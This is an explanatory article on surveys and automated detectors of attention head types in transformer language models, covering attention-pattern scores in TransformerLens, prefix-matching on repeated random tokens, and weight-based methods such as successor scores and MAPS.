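# Automated surveys and detectors of attention head types in transformers

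## Attention heads, head types and the surveys that count them

An attention head is one of the parallel units in a layer of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models and many image models. Heads move information from earlier words to the current word in a language model, and between patches of the picture in an image model. Researchers have found that some heads in trained models do something simple enough to name, such as attending to the previous word, and that heads with the same behaviour appear in many different models. A named function that heads in different models share is called a head type.

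Large models have thousands of heads, so researchers have written detectors, which are procedures that score every head for one head type. Heads that score above a chosen threshold are labeled with that type. Some heads pass the threshold without performing that type's function, and these are false positives. A survey applies detectors, or a method of writing descriptions of heads, to all the heads of one or more models.

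### What a head computes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer then adds to the vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream. Attention heads read from the residual stream and add to it. Because a layer's attention output is the sum of what its heads produce, one can study each head separately, and a head-by-head survey would make little sense otherwise.

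Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an example that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) give in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Counting the full stop, it has nine tokens. A head working at the ninth token, the second "cat", first gives each of the nine positions a weight, and the weights add up to 1. It then takes a transformed copy of the vector at each position, scales it by the weight, and adds the total to the residual stream at position nine. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the computation position by position. With vectors written as columns, the output of a head at position $i$ is

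$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad A_{i\cdot} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\!\left(\frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $d_h$ is the size of the head's internal vectors (64 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model). The softmax function turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The sum stops at $i$ because each position in a GPT-style model attends only to itself and earlier positions. The table of weights $A$ is the attention pattern. If its ninth row holds 0.9 at "sat" and 0.1 at the first "The", the head adds $0.9\,W_{OV}x_3 + 0.1\,W_{OV}x_1$ to the stream at the second "cat".

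$W_{QK}$, the QK (query and key) circuit, determines where a head attends, and $W_{OV}$, the OV (output and value) circuit, determines what it writes once it attends there. Neither can be inferred from the other. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" when a sentence puts Mary and John in a store and then continues "John gave a drink to". They found three late heads that attend to names and raise the probability of the name they attend to, and two other heads that also attend to names but lower that probability.

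Researchers test whether a model relies on a head by ablation, which means removing the head's output and measuring what gets worse. The simplest version sets the output to zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model depend on the head's average output as a fixed offset. They instead replaced the output with its average over a set of comparable sentences.

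### The head types

Most of the common types are easy to show on the cat sentence.

- A previous-token head attends to the position just before the current one. From the second "cat" it attends to the second "The".
- A duplicate-token head attends to earlier copies of the current token, here the first "cat". In the Mary and John sentence, Wang and colleagues found such heads active at the second "John", where their output signals that the name has occurred before.
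- An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token, attends to the token after it, and raises the probability of that token. From the second "cat" it attends to "sat" and makes "sat" more likely as the next word.
- A successor head maps an item of an ordered series to the next item, such as Monday to Tuesday. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) described the type in *Successor Heads*.
- A first-token head puts most of its attention on the first position, regardless of what the text is about. Another name for it is an attention sink, although some writers keep that term for the position that receives the attention.

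Induction takes two heads in different layers. According to Olsson and colleagues, a previous-token head first writes at "sat" the information that "cat" came before it. When "cat" appears again, the induction head, in a later layer, uses this information to attend to "sat". Models with a single layer therefore have no induction heads. Olsson and colleagues define the type by behaviour on repeated random tokens, since in ordinary text a head might attend to "sat" only because cats plausibly sit. They also acknowledge that their measurements form a continuum, with a clear subset of heads far above chance.

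First-token heads make sense because attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to move still has to put its attention somewhere. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B and found about 60% of their attention on sink positions, which include newlines and the opening stretch of the text as well as the first token. At both layers Oskin tested, moving a head's sink attention onto the 64 most recent tokens damaged predictions more than deleting the head, which fits the idea that sinks are a harmless place to put unneeded attention.

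Some head types are defined by the QK circuit, some by the OV circuit, and some by both. Previous-token, duplicate-token and first-token heads are named for their attention patterns, so they are QK types. Gould and colleagues test for successor heads using only the OV circuit. They pass tokens from eight kinds of series (numbers, days, months, letters and so on) through it, and a head qualifies if the correct next item ranks above every other item in the series for more than half of the tokens. Induction heads must both attend to the right place and promote the token they find there. A detector that uses only attention patterns will therefore miss successor heads and can check only half of the definition of an induction head.

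*The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) argues for adding a separate type to the list, the "Bloom filter" head, named after a compact data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. According to the paper, this head detects that a token has occurred before but does not go on to complete any pattern.

### Three questions behind a survey

People run surveys to answer at least three different questions, and an answer to one is a poor substitute for an answer to another.

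Identifying the heads of a given type requires a definition, a score and a threshold, and yields a list of heads. Software libraries include detectors for the most common types. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) is a typical recent example of the method. Its score is selectivity, which is the attention a head gives to the positions that a type predicts, divided by what uniform attention would give them. Xu takes the uniform value as $1/(T-k)$, for $T$ tokens and $k$ predicted positions. The head above, with 0.9 of its attention on "sat", has a selectivity of $0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$ for induction. Xu assigns each head to the class on which it scores highest, provided the score exceeds 30.

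This measure depends on text length. On Xu's synthetic texts of 256 tokens, the same attention of 0.9 would score about 230, and an attention of only 0.12 would pass the threshold of 30. Some of Xu's previous-token scores reach a million or more, which the formula cannot produce on texts of that length, so the actual calculation presumably divides by a much smaller number.

A researcher can start from a particular head and ask what it does, with no fixed list of answers. Wang and colleagues noticed that the heads which most directly raised the probability of "Mary" put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. They guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, and tested this by passing names through the OV circuits alone. The input name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good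 evidence that the heads copy names, but they may do other things on other text. Gould and colleagues describe their successor heads as polysemantic, meaning that one head performs several unrelated functions.

A survey's labels can cover most of a model's attention while describing few of its heads well. Oskin sorted the attention of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels into twelve operations, which together accounted for 82.7% of all attention outside the sinks. But for the median head, the best-fitting operation held only 23% of that head's attention, and Oskin classes 1,005 of the 1,024 heads as diffuse. The categories also describe where attention goes much more fully than what the heads accomplish with it. Over half of the non-sink attention falls into five categories that record only distance (the token itself, the one before, and three bands reaching 64 tokens back), and another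 18.4% goes to content words further away. The two induction categories together hold 3.4%.

Xu instead counts heads, and reports that 17–19% of them do identifiable specialised work in models spanning an eightfold range of size. The figure varies with the models tested. When Xu counted heads whose induction score beat a baseline of random target positions, the share was 18.1% and 18.5% in two smaller Pythia models, but ranged from 4.7% to 27.3% across three models in the billion-parameter class. Xu therefore limits the claim to models of one family and similar scale.

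### Why researchers automate the work

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads (12 layers of 12), which one person could inspect in an afternoon. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has 5,120 (80 layers of 64), according to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). At a minute per head, inspecting them all on a single text would take 85 hours. The largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 16,128 heads (126 layers of 128).

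(These totals count heads that compute their own queries. In the Llama 3 models, the heads of a layer share eight sets of keys and values, so in the 70B model eight heads use each set. Their attention patterns can still differ.)

Close study of individual heads has not kept up with these numbers. Wang and colleagues' explanation of how GPT-2 small handles one kind of sentence involves 26 heads, and they believed at the time that it was the largest effort of its kind. Comparing models multiplies the work. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 head ablations, too many to do by hand.

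### Two surveys from 2019

Researchers first used rules to sort heads in translation models and in BERT, a Google language model that reads text in both directions. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) leave the BERT studies out of their literature review, *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, and consider many of those studies' conclusions outdated. Current surveys still use methods similar to those in the BERT studies.

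Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation models with 48 heads in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. They ranked the heads by their contribution to the output, inspected the attention of the top ones, and wrote rules for the patterns they saw. A head was positional if its maximum attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice that position was the word before or after.

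Their rule for syntactic heads was more careful, because grammatically related words are often adjacent and a positional head would find many of them by chance. A head had to identify a given relation at least 10% more accurately than a baseline that always predicts the most frequent distance for that relation. In one English–Russian model, the best head for finding a verb's object was correct 78% of the time, against 41% for the baseline. The best head from noun to adjective reached 74% against a baseline of 72%, which falls short of the margin, while the best head from adjective to noun reached 82% against the same baseline.

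Voita and colleagues trained the model further with a penalty on every head it kept. Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered its BLEU score, the standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15. Heads with identified functions were removed last. This suggests that most of the heads that fitted no rule were unnecessary for translation, but they may still have contributed before pruning, since the model could adapt as heads were removed. Some heads did change function, and positional heads began to track syntax as well.

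In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) annotated about 400 attention maps by hand, each showing one head on one input, and sorted them into five classes. Four had a visible shape: vertical stripes (attention to BERT's special marker tokens), diagonals (attention to neighbouring words), a mixture of stripes and diagonals, and blocks (attention within one of two sentences). The fifth, "heterogeneous", took everything else. A small image classifier trained on these maps then labelled the rest, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.86 on the annotated set. The five classes had no numerical cut-off, so the classifier's decision served as the threshold.

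The leftover class was large, between 32% and 61% depending on the task. Unlike Voita's group, Kovaleva and colleagues treated it as an upper bound on the heads that might capture linguistic structure. In a separate test, they looked for heads that link a word to its semantic partners, such as "agitated" to "he" in "He was becoming agitated". Two of BERT's 144 heads scored above the 99th percentile of all heads. If that percentile comes from the 144 heads' own average scores, one or two heads will always exceed it, regardless of their function. Kovaleva and colleagues call the result limited evidence.

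## Running an attention-pattern detector on every head

TransformerLens is an open-source Python library for studying what happens inside language models. Its `detect_head` function scores every head in a model against a chosen attention pattern. The formulas below follow the source code, which TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026) reproduces in full.

### What detect_head computes

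The user supplies a model, a text and a detection pattern $D$, which is a square table with one row and one column for each token of the text. $D$ has a 1 wherever a head of the target type should attend and a 0 everywhere else. The function runs the model on the text, compares each head's attention pattern $A$ with $D$, and returns one score per head.

Users can build their own table or name one of three built-in patterns:

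- `previous_token_head` has 1s just below the diagonal, so each token should attend to the one before it.
- `duplicate_token_head` has a 1 wherever the current token matches an earlier one. The function compares every token with every other, then clears the diagonal (since each token matches itself) and everything above it.
- `induction_head` is the duplicate-token table shifted one column to the right. Each 1 moves from the earlier copy of the current token to the token after that copy.

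The function offers two ways to compare the tables, "mul" and "abs". For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$S_{\text{mul}} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} D_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}}, \qquad S_{\text{abs}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j} \left|A_{ij} - D_{ij}\right|$$

The "mul" score is the share of the head's attention that falls on cells marked 1 in the detection pattern. The "abs" score is 1 minus the average mismatch per row between the head's attention and the pattern. The official TransformerLens documentation for the *transformer_lens.head_detector* module recommends "mul" for quick exploration and "abs" for precise work. If a user predicts that a head splits its attention 0.2 and 0.8 between two tokens, only "abs" measures how closely the head matches that split.

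Two options remove some attention from the comparison. `exclude_bos` is meant for the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS), a marker that many models expect at the start of a text, but it blanks the first column whatever token is there. `exclude_current_token` blanks the diagonal. Both are off by default, and the default measure is "mul".

The exclusion options have different effects under the two measures. For "mul", the function sets the excluded cells to zero in the attention pattern, so they drop out of both sums. For "abs", it sets them to zero in the table of differences but still divides by $n$, so every excluded cell counts as a perfect match.

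### A worked example

Take the text BOS A B C A B C, with positions numbered 0 to 6. The induction table has three 1s. The second A (position 4) should attend to the first B (position 2), and the second B (position 5) to the first C (position 3). The second C (position 6) should attend to the second A (position 4), which follows the first C.

An ideal induction head attends to exactly these targets and rests on BOS at the other four positions, where it has nothing to copy. An idle head attends to BOS from every position. The code gives them these scores:

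| Setting | Ideal induction head | Idle head |
|---|---|---|
| "mul", nothing excluded | 0.43 | 0 |
| "mul", BOS excluded | 1 | undefined (0/0) |
| "abs", nothing excluded | 0.43 | −0.43 |
| "abs", BOS excluded | 1 | 0.57 |

With nothing excluded, the ideal head has 3 of its 7 units of attention on marked cells, so "mul" gives 3/7. Its four resting rows each differ from $D$ by 1, so "abs" gives 1 − 4/7, which is also 3/7. The idle head has the same four mismatches plus two in each of the last three rows, one for attention that should not be on BOS and one for attention missing from the target, so "abs" gives 1 − 10/7 = −3/7.

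Excluding BOS corrects the ideal head's score but inflates the idle head's. Under "abs", only the three missing targets still lower the idle head's score, so it gets 1 − 3/7 = 0.57 without doing any induction. In general it scores $1 - m/n$, where $m$ is the number of 1s in the table. On a 20-token sentence with one word repeated once, the idle head scores 0.95. On a sentence with no repeats it scores exactly 1, the same as the ideal head. A survey with these settings on short sentences could therefore list first-token heads as induction heads.

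Both the idle head and the ideal head score lower on longer texts. A word that occurs 25 times produces 300 marked cells, because each occurrence has a target after every earlier one, but a head's attention sums to only 1 in each row. In a 500-token passage where that is the only repeated word, the idle head would score 0.40 and the ideal head 0.45. The difference between them always equals the share of positions at which there is something to copy, here 24 out of 500. When "abs" is used with BOS excluded to find induction heads, the score therefore depends mostly on the text.

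"Mul" with BOS excluded has a different problem. A head that attends only to BOS gives 0/0, which the code returns as "not a number". Real heads usually put a little attention elsewhere, and the score then depends entirely on where it goes. A head would score a perfect 1 if it put 99% of its attention on BOS and 1% on the right targets in the last three rows, and attended only to BOS in the other rows.

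The default, "mul" with nothing excluded, is the safest of the four, but its maximum score depends on the text and the head type. An ideal induction head scores 0.43 on these seven tokens and just under 0.5 on a long sequence that appears twice. A perfect previous-token head scores 0.86 on the same seven tokens, because only the first has no token before it. A single cut-off of 0.5 would therefore accept a perfect previous-token head but reject a perfect induction head.

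Two quirks in the code can also distort a survey's results. If a user passes a list of texts with a built-in pattern, the function ignores the chosen measure, exclusions and selection of heads without warning. It scores each text with the default settings and averages the results. If a user reuses saved activations, running "mul" with BOS excluded overwrites the BOS column in the saved attention patterns, so a second run with BOS included would give the ideal head 1 instead of 0.43.

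### Prefix matching on repeated random tokens

The standard alternative looks only at positions where an induction head has something to find. Olsson and colleagues call the result the prefix-matching score. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026), a study of speech recognisers built on language models, gives a compact version. Draw $N$ random tokens, write the sequence out twice, and put BOS in front at position 0. Then

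$$PM = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{t=N+1}^{2N-1} A_{t,\,t-N+1}$$

For a token at position $t$ in the second copy, the earlier occurrence is at $t-N$, and the target is the token after it, at $t-N+1$. The score is the average attention from tokens in the second copy to their targets, excluding the last token, whose target lies in the second copy.

In the worked example, $N$ is 3, so the score is the average of $A_{4,2}$ and $A_{5,3}$. The ideal head scores 1, the idle head scores 0, and the head that puts 1% of its attention on the right targets scores 0.01. Attending to BOS during the first copy does not lower the score, so nothing needs to be excluded.

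Implementations can easily be off by one position. The blog post *induction heads* describes a detector that measured attention at $t-N$, the earlier copy of the current token, and so scored duplicate-token behaviour instead of induction. Olsson and colleagues' description of the calculation, taken literally, points to the token before the earlier copy, but their definition of an induction head requires attention to the token after it, as in the formula above.

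The same sequences can be used to score other types of head. A head's average attention from position $t$ to $t-N$ is its duplicate-token score, and its average attention to $t-1$ is its previous-token score. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) scores both types and induction heads on repeated random tokens, and adds "identity heads", which attend to the current token. Previous-token heads don't need repetition, so they can also be scored on text from the training distribution, as Olsson and colleagues did.

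### Choosing the input

With random tokens, a head can't find the target just by picking a plausible token, but the tokens can be so unlike the training data that the model performs badly. *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024), a tutorial for Google's interpretability library Penzai, reports that Gemma tends to do poorly on token IDs drawn uniformly at random. The tutorial instead uses a string of 20 digits, written twice.

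Digits cause a separate problem because there are only ten of them. In the tutorial's string, every digit that appears, except 3, appears at least twice before the repeat begins. An induction head therefore has several legitimate targets, but the formula above counts only one. Chance repeats matter much less with a large vocabulary. *Measuring Affinity* draws 100 tokens from 20,000, so about one sequence in five contains a chance repeat.

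A compromise is to restrict the vocabulary. Olsson and colleagues left out the most and least common tokens. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) draws from the middle of the vocabulary to avoid special tokens. Whichever tokens are used, a useful first check is whether the model can do the task. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* plots GPT-2 small's prediction error by position, which drops sharply when the second copy starts. In the Gemma tutorial, the probability of the correct digit rises from about 5–10% in the first copy to 80–100% after the first four digits of the second. If a model shows no such improvement, low scores may mean only that the input was unsuitable.

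Sequence length affects the score. Most of Gemma's candidate heads began attending to the right target only one or two tokens into the second copy. The tutorial speculates that this delay helps the model distinguish a real repeat from a single digit recurring by chance. Missing two positions lowers a head's score by 10% when $N$ is 20, but by only 0.2% when $N$ is 1,000, the length that *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses. Longer sequences also lower the score expected by chance. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014 with 50 tokens and 0.0007 with 1,000.

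Longer sequences also make the test easier to pass, because by the middle of the second copy dozens of consecutive tokens have matched. Oskin found that, on prose, positions following a two-token match received more than twice as much attention as those following a single-token match, and positions following a three-token match received even more. A high prefix-matching score is therefore weak evidence that a head responds to an isolated repeated word.

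With more than two copies, a token can have several valid targets, and the researcher must decide how to count them. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) uses four copies and adds up the attention to every valid target before averaging over tokens, so a perfect head can score 1. Olsson and colleagues also used four copies, each with 25 tokens, but they describe an average over all the target cells. Taken literally, their description gives a maximum score of 0.5, because 75 positions with one unit of attention each share 150 target cells.

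Summing attention over all earlier copies is safer than counting only the nearest, because heads do not treat the copies alike. Saanum (2025) tested sequences in which the same tokens recurred in different contexts, and most of the induction heads attended more to the target from the matching context. One head attended evenly across contexts for the first three repetitions and then switched to the matching one. A detector that counted only the nearest copy would underrate such a head. The problem does not arise when a sequence of distinct tokens appears exactly twice, because each token then has only one earlier copy.

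The number of sequences also varies widely, and few papers explain their choice. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* uses 25 sequences for robustness, up from 5 in earlier work.

| Source | Tokens × copies | Tokens drawn from | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 × 4 | all but the most and least common | 10 |
| TransformerLens notebook | 50 × 2 | IDs 1,000 to 9,999 | 10 |
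| *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* | 50 × 4 | text, speech or both | 25 |
| *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* | 50 × 2 | middle of the vocabulary | 30 |
| *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* | 50 × 2 | whole vocabulary | 40 |
| *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* | 100 × 2 | IDs 0 to 20,000 | 128 |

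Each sequence supplies dozens of measurements per head, so even ten sequences give several hundred. Using more sequences reduces sampling noise, which matters mostly for heads near a threshold. It does not correct for a poor choice of vocabulary or sequence length, because that choice affects every sequence in the same way.

One can also compute the score on ordinary text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a tool for browsing attention heads, averages attention over the places in a standard dataset where the current token has occurred before. This measures heads under the conditions the model was built for, but a head might again be attending to a word because it is plausible. The score still counts only exact token matches, so it does not track the fuzzier forms of induction that Luger and colleagues found in later layers. There is also less induction to measure, since single-token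 induction accounts for under 2% of attention on prose in Oskin's data.

Results on repeated random tokens and natural text can differ considerably. *Some common confusion about induction heads* argues that scores on repeated random tokens are good at finding heads likely to be involved in processing context, but don't show what those heads do on natural text. In a small example from the Gemma tutorial, forcing the ten highest-scoring heads to attend only to BOS severely damaged the model's ability to repeat digits and somewhat reduced its accuracy on a repeated list of random words. It made very little difference on the other examples, which included a sentence containing a repeated warning. A survey meant to describe a model's ordinary behaviour should probably report scores on both kinds of input.

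### Getting the attention weights

A detector needs each head's full attention pattern, which many models do not return by default. Fast attention routines compute a head's output without storing the pattern. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the usual way to run open models, users generally have to request the attention weights and select the slower "eager" form of attention.

Interpretability libraries capture attention weights by attaching code at the point where the model computes them. The Gemma tutorial adds a step after every softmax that saves the patterns of all 448 heads in one run. In TransformerLens, the attachment point is `hook_pattern`. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced TransformerBridge, a new interface that wraps the Hugging Face version of a model instead of reimplementing it and supports 48 architectures.

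`detect_head` is still written for the older HookedTransformer interface, which Larson intends to remove in the next major version. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the main calls that `detect_head` relies on work the same way on the bridge. It will therefore probably run there, but users should check the output on a model they know.

Memory limits how long the text can be, because the size of an attention pattern grows with the square of the text's length. At two bytes per weight, the patterns for all 5,120 heads of Llama 3.1 70B take about 0.1 gigabytes for 101 tokens and about 41 gigabytes for 2,001 tokens. By default, `detect_head` also saves every other activation in the model. A user can avoid this by saving only the attention patterns and passing them to the function, or by adding up the scores layer by layer and discarding each pattern after use.

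### What the library leaves to the user

`detect_head` scores heads but does not label them. It does not set a threshold, estimate what score a head would get by chance, or test what the head writes once it attends. The lack of an output test matters most for induction heads. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports the prefix-matching score separately from the head's contribution to the probability of the repeated token. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement* sets separate thresholds for prefix matching and copying, and only 7 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pass both.

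Many tools and papers rank heads instead of setting a threshold. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, has a head finder on all its model pages. For one Gemma 3 model with 768 heads, it lists the top eight by whichever score the user selects, such as induction or previous-token attention. *Induction Head Origins* labels the top $k$ heads as induction heads. Ranking works well enough for choosing heads to ablate, but it cannot show how common a type is, because the researcher sets the number of heads in advance and would get that many even from a model with no induction heads.

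The scores sometimes have a clear gap where a threshold can be set. In *Measuring Affinity*, three duplicate-token heads score far above all the others, so a wide range of thresholds would select the same three. The scores for previous-token and induction heads decline gradually, so any count of those types depends on a threshold that the researcher has to justify by other means, such as a comparison with chance.

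## Scoring heads from their weights

Finding successor heads and the copying half of induction requires examining the OV circuit. Because this circuit is a fixed matrix, researchers can examine it without running the model on any text.

### From a matrix to a table of tokens

A language model starts by looking up each token's vector in an embedding matrix $E$. It finishes by multiplying the residual stream by an unembedding matrix $U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token. Placing a head's OV circuit between these two matrices gives

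$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

Vectors are rows here, so $W_{VO}$ is the transpose of the $W_{OV}$ in the earlier formula. If the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens and the residual stream has $d$ dimensions, then $E$ is $|V| \times d$, $W_{VO}$ is $d \times d$ and $U$ is $d \times |V|$, so $M$ has one row and one column for every token. The entry in row $s$ and column $t$ is roughly the amount that the head adds directly to the logit of $t$ when it puts all its attention on $s$. For example, sorting the row for "France" ranks the vocabulary by how strongly the head promotes each token after attending to "France". If a head copies tokens, its $M$ has large values on the diagonal.

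The three matrices do not change after training, so the table is the same for every input. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion entries per head, and the 130,000 tokens of Llama 3.1 give nearly 17 billion. In practice, a survey computes only the rows for the tokens it tests.

These rows are not independent. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the OV matrix has a rank of only $d_h$, the size of the head's internal vectors. In GPT-2 small, a head must fit everything it passes on about a token into 64 numbers. A head that maps countries to capitals must use the same 64 numbers for every other token in the vocabulary, so some of the mappings in its table are probably by-products that the model never uses.

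*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) places the QK circuit between two copies of the embedding matrix, which gives a table of attention scores for every pair of tokens. The paper studies small models in which the residual stream is an exact sum of token embeddings and head outputs. Ordinary language models also have an MLP (multilayer perceptron) in each layer, which transforms the vector at each position separately, so a head in a later layer never receives the raw embedding.

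### The successor score

Gould and colleagues allow for this by sending each token through the first MLP before it reaches the head. Their score takes four steps:

1. Take a token from an ordered series, such as "Monday", and compute its vector after the first MLP.
2. Multiply this vector by the head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding matrix, which gives a logit for every token.
3. Keep only the logits of tokens in the same series, here the days of the week, and check whether the correct next item has the highest.
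4. Repeat for every token in the test set. The score is the share of tokens for which the next item wins, and a head needs more than half to count as a successor head.

Ameisen and Batson (2024), in *Circuits Updates*, repeated the test informally on an 18-layer model. Their reason for the first step is that the tokens' vectors changed sharply between the embedding and the output of the first MLP. They got the vectors by running whole sequences through the model, so their version does need a little text. The scores were sensible even for heads in late layers, although the vectors came from an early layer.

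Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They also found mod-10 features, which represent a number by its remainder after division by 10 and underlie how the heads increment in different models. On ordinary text, one successor head in a Pythia model also completed acronyms, copied earlier tokens and predicted numbers larger than an earlier one. The successor score does not detect these other functions because it tests only items from a series.

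In the 18-layer model, the best head mapped about 80% of tokens to their successors, and the second about 60%. This test was harder than the original because the successor had to score higher than the tokens of every series, not only its own. Most of the second head's errors involved related tokens, such as confusing numerals with number words, and some of these would not count as errors under the original rule.

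Ameisen and Batson then checked whether the model relied on these heads. They ran it on series such as "1 2 3 4 5", replaced each head's output with its average and measured the effect on the logit of the correct next item. The three heads with the best weight scores ranked first, third and fifth by effect. The second- and fourth-ranked heads were in layers 3 and 5, well before the successor heads in layers 10, 11 and 13, and may prepare the information that the successor heads use. The result is encouraging for a score that ignores attention, but it comes from one model, and Ameisen and Batson present the work as preliminary.

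Attention alone is a weaker guide. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) looked for successor heads in three models by measuring how much each head attends to the latest item shown. All three models did the task with 76% to 81% accuracy. In OLMo 1B and OLMoE, the top candidates put at least 78% of their attention on the latest item. The top candidate in Pythia 1B put 91% on the previous token and only 7% on the latest item. The paper concludes that Pythia continues a series by a different mechanism. The screen may instead have picked out a previous-token head, and computing the head's successor score would help decide between the two explanations.

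### MAPS: the same idea for twenty relations

A successor score covers one relation between tokens. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended the method to any relation that one can write as a list of token pairs. They call it MAPS, for Mapping Attention head ParameterS. If $D_R$ is a list of pairs $(s,t)$ for a relation $R$, such as countries and their capitals, a head's relation score is

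$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbb{1}\left[\,t \in \text{top-}k(m_s)\,\right]$$

where $m_s$ is the row of $M$ for token $s$, and the term in the sum is 1 if $t$ is among the $k$ highest entries in that row and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that a head ranks five capitals as follows. The pairs are real but the ranks are invented.

| Country | Capital | Rank of the capital in the country's row |
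|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | 1 |
| Egypt | Cairo | 4 |
| Chile | Santiago | 8 |
| Bulgaria | Sofia | 18 |
| England | London | 212 |

With $k = 10$, three of the five capitals count and the score is 0.6. With $k = 25$, Sofia also counts and the score is 0.8. Each relation also has a suppressive variant, for heads that lower the probability of the target. For this variant, a capital counts if it is among the top $k$ after reversing the signs in the row, so it must be one of the $k$ tokens that the head pushes down most.

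Elhelo and Geva tested 20 relations in four categories: algorithmic (such as copying a name or giving a word's first letter), knowledge (country to capital), linguistic (adjective to comparative) and translation. The models were GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. For each model, they used only pairs in which both words are single tokens and dropped any relation left with 30 pairs or fewer. This left 19 relations for the Llama models, 18 for GPT-2 xl and Phi-2, and 15 for the Pythia models.

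They followed the successor-head work in applying the first MLP to the embeddings, except in Llama-3.1 70B, where results were better without it. They set $k$ to 10 for most relations and to 1 for the two copying relations. For the Llama models, they used 25 and 3 instead, because a larger vocabulary has more tokens for the same concept. Llama 3.1 has at least 13 tokens for "water", including French, German and Spanish ones, compared with five in Pythia.

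### The 15% threshold

Elhelo and Geva say a head implements a relation if its score reaches 15%, a low threshold compared with the successor score's 50%. The Pythia models had 32 country–capital pairs, so five correct capitals are enough. Each head is also tested dozens of times, once for every relation and every suppressive variant, which makes some accidental passes more likely.

To check the threshold, Elhelo and Geva replaced the OV matrices with random ones that had the same average and spread as the real matrices in each layer. In five of the six models, none of the random matrices passed. In the sixth, GPT-2 xl, 5 out of 1,200 passed, compared with 250 of the trained heads. So similarity between the embeddings of related words is not enough to make many heads pass.

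The comparison does not rule out a head that promotes the right kind of word but not the right word. With $k = 10$ and 32 pairs, a head that promotes the same ten capitals whichever country it attends to would score 31% and pass easily, provided those ten capitals were on the list. In Llama, with $k = 25$ and 45 pairs, a head that always promotes the same 25 listed capitals would score 56%. The problem is worse for a relation such as noun to pronoun, which has only a few possible answers. A random matrix would almost never show this pattern, because nothing makes it promote capitals or pronouns over other words.

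Some evidence suggests that real heads behave like this. When Ameisen and Batson looked for patterns shared by the heads of their model, they found one that mapped every English number and numeral to a nearly even mixture of small numbers, such as "two", "3" and "fourth". Such a pattern could do well on a top-ten test. It would do badly on the successor score, which requires the right item to come first, since a head that always ranks Thursday first is right for only one day in seven. A simple control for MAPS would be to shuffle the pairs, so that France is paired with Cairo, and score the heads again. A head that maps countries to their capitals should lose nearly all of its score, while a head that promotes the same list of capitals for every country should keep it.

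### Do the scores match what the heads do?

Elhelo and Geva compared the weight scores with behaviour by giving the models prompts such as "This is a document about England". They took each head's actual output at the last word, multiplied it by the unembedding matrix and checked whether "London" was among the top $k$ tokens. They repeated this for every pair to give each head a second score, then correlated the two scores across all the heads of a model. They ran this comparison twice, once with the head's attention forced onto the word itself and once with its normal attention.

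In Llama-3.1 8B with forced attention, the correlation was 0.95 for name copying and 0.85 for country to capital, but only 0.46 for matching products to companies and 0.44 for matching jobs to workplaces. These four correlations changed little with normal attention, but the correlation for a word's last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36. Some drops were larger in other models. For copying in Pythia 6.9B, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.45.

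Elhelo and Geva suggest that some of the correlations are low because no head implements the relation well. The results for jobs and workplaces in Llama-3.1 8B support this, since the best head scored only 0.10. But the best head for homophones scored even lower, at 0.08, and the correlation for that relation was 0.85. A few strong heads could account for much of the 0.95 correlation for name copying, since only three of this model's 1,024 heads pass the threshold for that relation.

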